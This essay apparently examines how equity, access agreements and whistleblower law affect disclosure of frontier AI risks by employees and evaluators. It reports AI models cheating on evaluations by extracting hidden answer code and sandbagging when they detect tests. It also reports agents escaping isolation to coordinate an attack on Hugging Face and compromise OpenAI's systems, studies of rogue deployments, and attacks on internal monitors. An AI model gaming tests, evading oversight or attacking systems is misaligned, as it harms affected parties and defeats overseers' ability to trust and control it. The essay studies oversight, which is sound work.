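Kokotajlo's family had about 85% of its wealth in OpenAI, so a 10% fall in the company's value would have cost the family 8.5% of its wealth. One researcher's warning will rarely move the price that much, so speaking out usually costs the researcher little through the share price. Pressure from colleagues may matter more, because they would share the loss. A critic who delays a share sale could cost colleagues the money they need for a house deposit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The company was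 then preparing a sale of staff shares that valued it at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Many employees admired Altman or believed that the board had acted badly, and some may have signed because everyone around them had. They also had a financial reason to sign, so the letter is weak evidence of what they would have said without one.

People do not always think about their shares when they speak. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) in July that he was "stressing" about his locked-up equity, which was a huge proportion of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues did not dwell on theirs.

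At a private company, the timing of equity sales gives employees another reason to delay criticism. An employee who expects a tender offer in October has little to gain from criticising the company in August. After October, they may still have half their units and start waiting for the next offer. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by Aspiriant, which sells financial advice to such employees, tells them to check the eligibility rules for each sale and warns that a public offering may bring a further delay.

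### What changes when a company lists its shares

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. In the long run this should make its staff freer to speak, because once employees can sell their shares on a stock exchange, the company can no longer punish them by leaving them out of a private sale.

Employees face more restrictions in the months around a public offering. American securities law limits what a company may say about itself outside its prospectus, to prevent it from exciting investors with claims it hasn't properly disclosed. Lawyers therefore usually tell everyone at the company to avoid discussing the business in public. A worried engineer may not want to risk breaking the rule, even if they aren't trying to sell shares. After the offering, a lock-up agreement typically prevents employees from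 selling their shares for up to six months.

The share price can move a lot in that time. Anthropic's shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to *Fortune*. An employee with 20,000 shares would have had $1.66 million at the offer price and about $2.4 million two weeks later. If a lock-up prevented them from selling, they could not have secured the extra $750,000, and might reasonably wait until they could sell before saying anything that might lower the price.

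After the lock-up ends, insider trading law still forbids employees to trade on important information that the public does not have. Suppose an engineer knows that a model failed a major safety test and that the company has not disclosed the failure. She can't lawfully sell her shares before the news comes out, and the share price may fall when it does. She therefore has a financial reason to hope the failure stays secret.

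When a company lists its shares, its employees also gain protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Employees must report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, and those who suffer retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. Employees cannot waive these rights by contract. The Dodd-Frank Act offers larger damages, but only to people who have reported to the SEC.

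These laws protect an AI employee who reports a danger if her report also exposes a deception. If a company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, and an engineer reports to the SEC that it skipped a test, she has a good claim to protection. If the company tested the model, published an accurate result and released it anyway, she has nothing to report under these laws, even if she thinks the decision catastrophic. Sarbanes-Oxley also does not protect disclosures to the press. For that reason, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2011 against two Boeing auditors who had taken their concerns to a newspaper.

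DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly listed for years, but American courts have generally refused to apply the act's protection to people who work abroad. DeepMind's engineers in London would probably have to rely on British law.

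## Outside evaluators and access to frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Outside evaluators usually own no shares in the AI companies they examine, so those companies can't threaten their savings. But evaluators need a company's consent for most of their work. A developer keeps a frontier model's weights on its own servers, and outsiders need permission to query the model before its release. Companies use some models only internally, and an evaluator needs the company's consent to study one, much as the WHO needed China's consent to enter Wuhan.

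### What a company can let an evaluator see

The simplest form of access is the public interface, where an evaluator types questions and reads answers like any customer. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it is able to. Companies therefore sometimes provide a version without safeguards. They may also show evaluators the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that it detected a test and deliberately did badly. A company can also share records of incidents where its models misbehaved, let evaluators interview staff, or have them work in its offices.

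*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers, and sometimes the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all the internal calculations and retrain the model.

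How much access evaluators have to a model can determine whether they find a danger. Suppose a model gives a usable recipe for a weapon an average of once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the recipe. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs can estimate how likely the recipe is without waiting for the model to produce it.

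Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining the depth of access with the amount of information evaluators receive. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for models with much greater capabilities or cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for but does not define. Evaluators also need time, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

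Companies have some reason to hesitate before giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design, and one who has studied the safeguards knows how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues think contracts and technical controls can manage these risks, as they do in other industries.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, has published more of this work than most evaluators. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. The model's developer took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

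### What OpenAI could block

On 26 June 2026, METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and answers to questions about its practices. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, this was still black-box access, though METR received more than the minimum information.

METR disclosed at the top of the report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval of this post". METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was a check for confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. METR also said that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust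 formal oversight.

METR's assurance that it changed nothing after the review is credible, partly because METR also volunteered the less flattering fact beside it. OpenAI's lawyers probably did not rewrite the conclusions. But METR knew while drafting who would review the text, and its assurance doesn't rule out that it softened sentences before sending them.

Because OpenAI has a legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions, METR's silence about a danger would be weak evidence of safety. The right alone does not show that OpenAI has ever blocked a conclusion. METR disclosed the right, so readers can take it into account, which they could not do with OpenAI's secret exit agreements.

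The right to block mattered for this report because METR's own main test had given no clear result. The test measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion like this to the extent that those scores were not public.

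METR also relied on OpenAI for reports of the model's misbehaviour inside the company. It found these reassuring, since a company that notices and reports small problems would probably notice large ones. But it warned that if future models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to hide it, and that an evaluator would need deep access to internal systems to find out.

The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and treat both their results and the contract terms as confidential. One excerpt exempts results from publicly available versions of a model, but not from versions that OpenAI never released. OpenAI would therefore still control the results of tests on a model without safeguards, which are often the most revealing. METR's contract may be different. OpenAI also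 wrote that it reviews publications for "factual accuracy", which is broader than the confidentiality check that METR described and could easily extend to disagreements over whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says payment never depends on the results. METR says it is funded by donations and accepts free use of the models but declines payment. Declining payment removes the financial incentive that auditors have to keep a client, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation.

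### A pilot that companies could quietly leave

In February and March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, to find out whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. They could redact that information but had no right to approve the report. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

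However, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. If ten companies joined such a study and the two with alarming practices withdrew, the evaluator could publish an accurate report on the eight well-run companies that remained, and readers would never learn about the other two. Outsiders don't know whether any company left METR's pilot.

METR also admitted that its need for good relationships had affected its judgement. It had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". An editor with no stake in the outcome might have cut such claims too, but METR gave this explanation while discussing how its relationships had influenced the work. Bernard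 Feld made a similar admission in a private letter in 1965, writing that he had taken a more "establishment" attitude at Pugwash to please Washington. METR published its admission with its findings.

METR also restricts information internally. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules are a milder form of the compartmentalisation that General Groves imposed at Los Alamos. Companies would be foolish to share secrets without them, but they also mean that few colleagues can check a worried researcher's reasoning.

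### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents try to break into software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

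Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that OpenAI chose the scope of their investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as only 7 to 13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. The investigators could describe what the agents had done but not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

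OpenAI originally planned for the three investigators to spend two days on its premises. After they noted problems in their private drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, first to explain how it had assembled the data and then to provide a more complete set of transcripts. Being candid with the company seems to have got them more access in this case, and they spent six days there in total. They also used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they still could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

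OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, whereas METR had left the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol report unchanged. In a footnote they wrote that their awareness that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

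One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote more bluntly that week in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Blog posts are usually livelier than technical reports, so the difference in tone does not prove that OpenAI's comments muted the official report. The post does show that an investigator could publicly express alarm while METR still depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

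### METR's criticism of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviews parts of them. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic agreed to make changes. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded.

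In its August risk report, Anthropic said there was a low risk that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, would cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

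Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its internal risk report. The company made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. METR called the review "relatively lightweight". Its staff read the report and judged the argument, but did not investigate Anthropic's systems.

METR published these reviews, so access does not always keep evaluators silent. Reading the private version also made METR more critical of the monitoring. The criticism does not seem to have hurt METR, because three months after the May review Anthropic let METR staff start a much longer investigation inside the company. The financial analysts in Mayew's study, by contrast, lost access to managers after downgrading a company.

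These are still only a few reviews of one company, done when it had good reason to tolerate criticism. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, so vetoing a review a month later would have been embarrassing. Anthropic also gains more credibility from an evaluator that criticizes it than from one that flatters it. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a company should withdraw a model earning billions of dollars.

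The reviews are therefore evidence against the claim that dependence on access stops evaluators from criticising companies. They are still consistent with a weaker claim, which METR itself has confirmed, that wanting to keep a relationship with a company affects what evaluators emphasise and which redactions they fight.

### Researchers without an agreement

Most people who test AI systems have no agreement with the developer. They use ordinary accounts, and companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, even though safety research may require them. A company can suspend the account of a researcher who makes such attempts, and the researcher then can't check whether the company has fixed the problem. For example, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce scenes from films almost exactly.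 His complaint was about copyright, but a company could do the same to someone who found that its chatbot gave instructions for making a weapon.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who work in good faith and report flaws responsibly, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue them for their research, and a technical safe harbour is its promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Researchers need both because losing an account can stop their work even if the company has promised not to sue.

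To a company, a researcher asking a model about pathogens looks just like a terrorist asking the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, and give people a way to appeal a suspension. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours that protect only those who follow established best practices and that avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for harm a researcher caused.

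A safe harbour protects someone who already has access. It would help researchers find flaws in a released chatbot, but it would not require a company to let anyone examine an unreleased model or its incident records.

### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators have access similar to an employee's and usually work in the company's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues date the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The Hugging Face investigation was the second.

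METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

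METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"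 would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain it was. METR published this comparison within three months, whereas historians waited decades to compare nuclear scientists' secret writings with what the public was told.

Evaluators can have deeper access and still give readers less evidence to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could recognise an evaluator who was incompetent or too friendly. She thought careful readers could interpret the Hugging Face report about as well as she could. Readers of the November estimate have to trust METR much more, though some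 of what Anthropic withheld may have been valuable to competitors.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose settling the terms before an assessment starts. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and a company that refused a request would have to give a specific reason. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether redactions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body. Under these terms, METR could not have let companies withdraw without public disclosure.

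They also suggest limiting what information evaluators can take offsite. This protects trade secrets, but it could leave the company holding the evaluator's notes about it. In a dispute, the evaluator might then be unable to prove what it had seen. A sealed copy with a regulator or an independent lawyer would reduce that risk. A company can also dismiss the people an evaluator works with, as OpenAI did with METR's contact there.

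Brundage and colleagues want something closer to financial auditing. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a body to audit the auditors. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI partly to be more independent, now works at an organisation that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for evaluators, including METR. They would gain influence from the proposal, but they know better than most what companies now refuse to show.

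Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which evaluators rely heavily on what a company tells them. The highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say this is not yet possible. METR's reports are far from that standard.

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish its results and adds that companies signing a White House accord had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is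 in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on a company they evaluate or hold equity in it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails this test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection is fair, but METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that the ties have not made it uncritical, and few people without such ties have the necessary expertise.

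Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the law gives those supervisors their access, and a bank cannot send them away for writing a harsh report. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with its AI safety law, but the company still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

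## Dismissals, resignations and whistleblower law at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who know a company's systems well enough to tell them which records to ask for. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical point of contact, did this for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. METR published its report in late August 2026, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues about a month later.

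### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All three worked on safety. Korbak studied how well people can catch a model's dangerous plans by reading its chain of thought, and had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and was seeking an agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before helping to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These job descriptions come from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers' open letter of 8 October to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI.

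The trouble seems to have started on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that raised its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI set out to find the source of the leak. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The authorities had just arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to worry about spies.

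OpenAI dismissed the safety team members on 1 October, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the head of safety told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not,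 the executive's messages appeared among her own, and she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the Astra story and point out that it damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. This is a fair point about motive, though someone who opposed such designs might also have wanted the public to know about them. They say they acted within their jobs, and that the rules for working with outside investigators were still being written during the Hugging Face inquiry. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. That may be true, but it means he did share documents. He and the company may simply disagree about which details were sensitive, as Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI did in 2024.

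OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The reasons the researchers report don't settle which account is right. Talking too much to safety groups could mean revealing trade secrets or embarrassing information, and the reason Wang reports has no obvious connection to safety or to the leak.

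OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the policies or the recipients, and news reports disagree about the information. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing on details of its model designs, while Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the *Journal* also reported that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The dispute is hard to resolve because neither side can produce the disappearing messages to show what they said.

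A model's design is a genuine trade secret, and it also determines whether anyone can read the model's reasoning. A safety researcher therefore can't always explain the danger to an outsider without revealing details a rival would want.

The three wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so and no longer work there, but an unexplained dismissal is especially likely to frighten employees because they cannot tell what to avoid. After Harry Hannah lost his clearance, for example, a colleague wondered whether his writings had been the cause. By early October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which popularised a term Wang had coined. If a similar petition now attracted far fewer signatures, that would be better evidence of a change than the researchers' impressions.

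In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter also described a warning from two OpenAI employees. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, they told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August.

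These two employees had spoken up, and later events suggest that they were right. On the day of Casar's letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack you have already studied, so the older system might have missed the breach even with more care. Still, the public learned of the employees' warning only after the attack, through the *New York Times*.

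The dismissals have not ended OpenAI's work with outsiders, although the three had feared they might. In late October the company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors but gave no date. It had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place.

### People who resigned

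Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He posted his resignation letter on X, and it had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Three senators who had disagreed about AI then backed the same legislation. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

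Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. Geoffrey Hinton had made the same argument three years earlier after leaving Google, and it required no secret information, but Coxon's recent work on frontier models probably made people more willing to listen. Without a record of what he told colleagues before September, it is unclear whether he had changed his mind or had already been saying this privately. He was also due to speak at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of AI companies. The council's speaker had invited AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A hearing can reveal more than a former insider's letter because members can ask about facts he left out, as senators did with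 Wolfgang Panofsky in 1969.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a more reserved letter. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave no example from inside the company, so readers could not tell whether he meant a particular decision at Anthropic, commercial pressure in general or his own conscience.

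Two people who left OpenAI early in 2026 were more specific, but they objected to things the public already knew about. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned in February, when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the *New York Times* that users had told the chatbot their medical fears and private beliefs, and that advertising would tempt the company to exploit them. She also wrote that, while working there, she had slowly come to think OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, and this change of opinion led her to leave. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without human approval.

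Leaving Google DeepMind mostly changed whom Turner addressed. He had already lobbied executives against the Pentagon deal that he criticised after he left, so he probably did not invent his objection to explain his departure.

These resignations gave the public many opinions but few new facts about dangerous models. This may be partly because confidentiality agreements still bind people after they resign, so they can safely publish their values and predictions but not test results. People with the most worrying evidence may also be less likely to resign in public, since they might prefer to stay and fix the problem or tell a regulator privately.

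### One disclosure under California law

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives expert help in making a nerve agent. The company promised in its published safety framework to run a second round of tests before releasing any such model, but her managers cancel that round to meet a launch date two weeks away. The legal consequences of speaking up would depend on whether she told a manager, the state attorney general, a member of Congress, an outside safety group or a newspaper.

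Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of a law or regulation. She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Although the section covers employees in any job, until recently it would not have helped an engineer who thought her company was about to do something dangerous but lawful.

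California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and changed this in two ways. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. Cancelling a promised test can therefore violate state law, so the engineer can use the general whistleblower section too. SB 53 also forbids retaliation for some reports of danger even if the company has broken no rule. The employee must have good grounds for believing that, because of a catastrophic risk, what the company is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety.

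A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
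- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The nerve agent fits the first of these. A chatbot that encouraged 60 users to kill themselves in separate conversations would probably not qualify, because the deaths would not come from one incident. The statute also sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. If the engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will use the model to kill more than 50 people, a judge would have to decide whether 2% is enough.

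SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover outside contractors, or an engineer who builds data centres and sees the same test result. Earlier versions of the bill included contractors and advisers, but legislators narrowed it. The general law would still protect the data centre engineer for reporting the cancelled test, because cancelling it would be a violation, but not for reporting the danger itself if the company had followed all its rules.

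In the table, the person making the disclosure is a safety engineer. The last column shows a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Who she tells | General California law (cancelled test) | SB 53 (danger) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| State attorney general | Protected | Protected | Probably protected |
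| Member of Congress | Protected if she testifies to an inquiry; otherwise unclear | Probably protected, as a "federal authority" | Protected |
| Outside safety group | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

If a company dismissed an employee after she made a protected report, the burden of proof would be much the same as in American nuclear whistleblower law. The company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, and it might point to some other breach, such as a message sent on an unapproved app. An employee who keeps careful records and follows every information rule therefore has a much better case, although someone who has just found a danger may not think to do either.

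Even if the law protects her from dismissal, she could still be sued over trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could take evidence of the cancelled test to a lawyer before deciding whom else to tell. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a safety group or a newspaper, or disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

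California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may also be unusually receptive to tips. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and AI risks. An investigator with an open inquiry can check a tip against other evidence, which a newspaper usually can't do.

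### The same disclosure in Europe

If the engineer worked in Paris, she would have more options. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers, contractors, former employees and job applicants who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them and reduce "systemic risks", so cancelling a test of a model's chemical weapons knowledge could well be a breach. She could report it to her employer or directly to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has had an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

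She might also be able to go to the press. The directive protects a public disclosure if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action, normally within three months. She can skip that step if she has reasonable grounds to think the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that the authority would probably not deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. A launch in two weeks might count as imminent. The directive's preamble lists civil society organisations and trade unions alongside the media as recipients of public disclosures, so a disclosure to a safety group could be protected on the same conditions.

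The directive still protects European workers only when they report a breach of law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. A researcher's belief that the whole industry is moving too fast doesn't qualify. The directive also doesn't cover DeepMind's staff in London.

### What a federal law would add

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. An employer could not use an arbitration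 clause to keep the case out of court.

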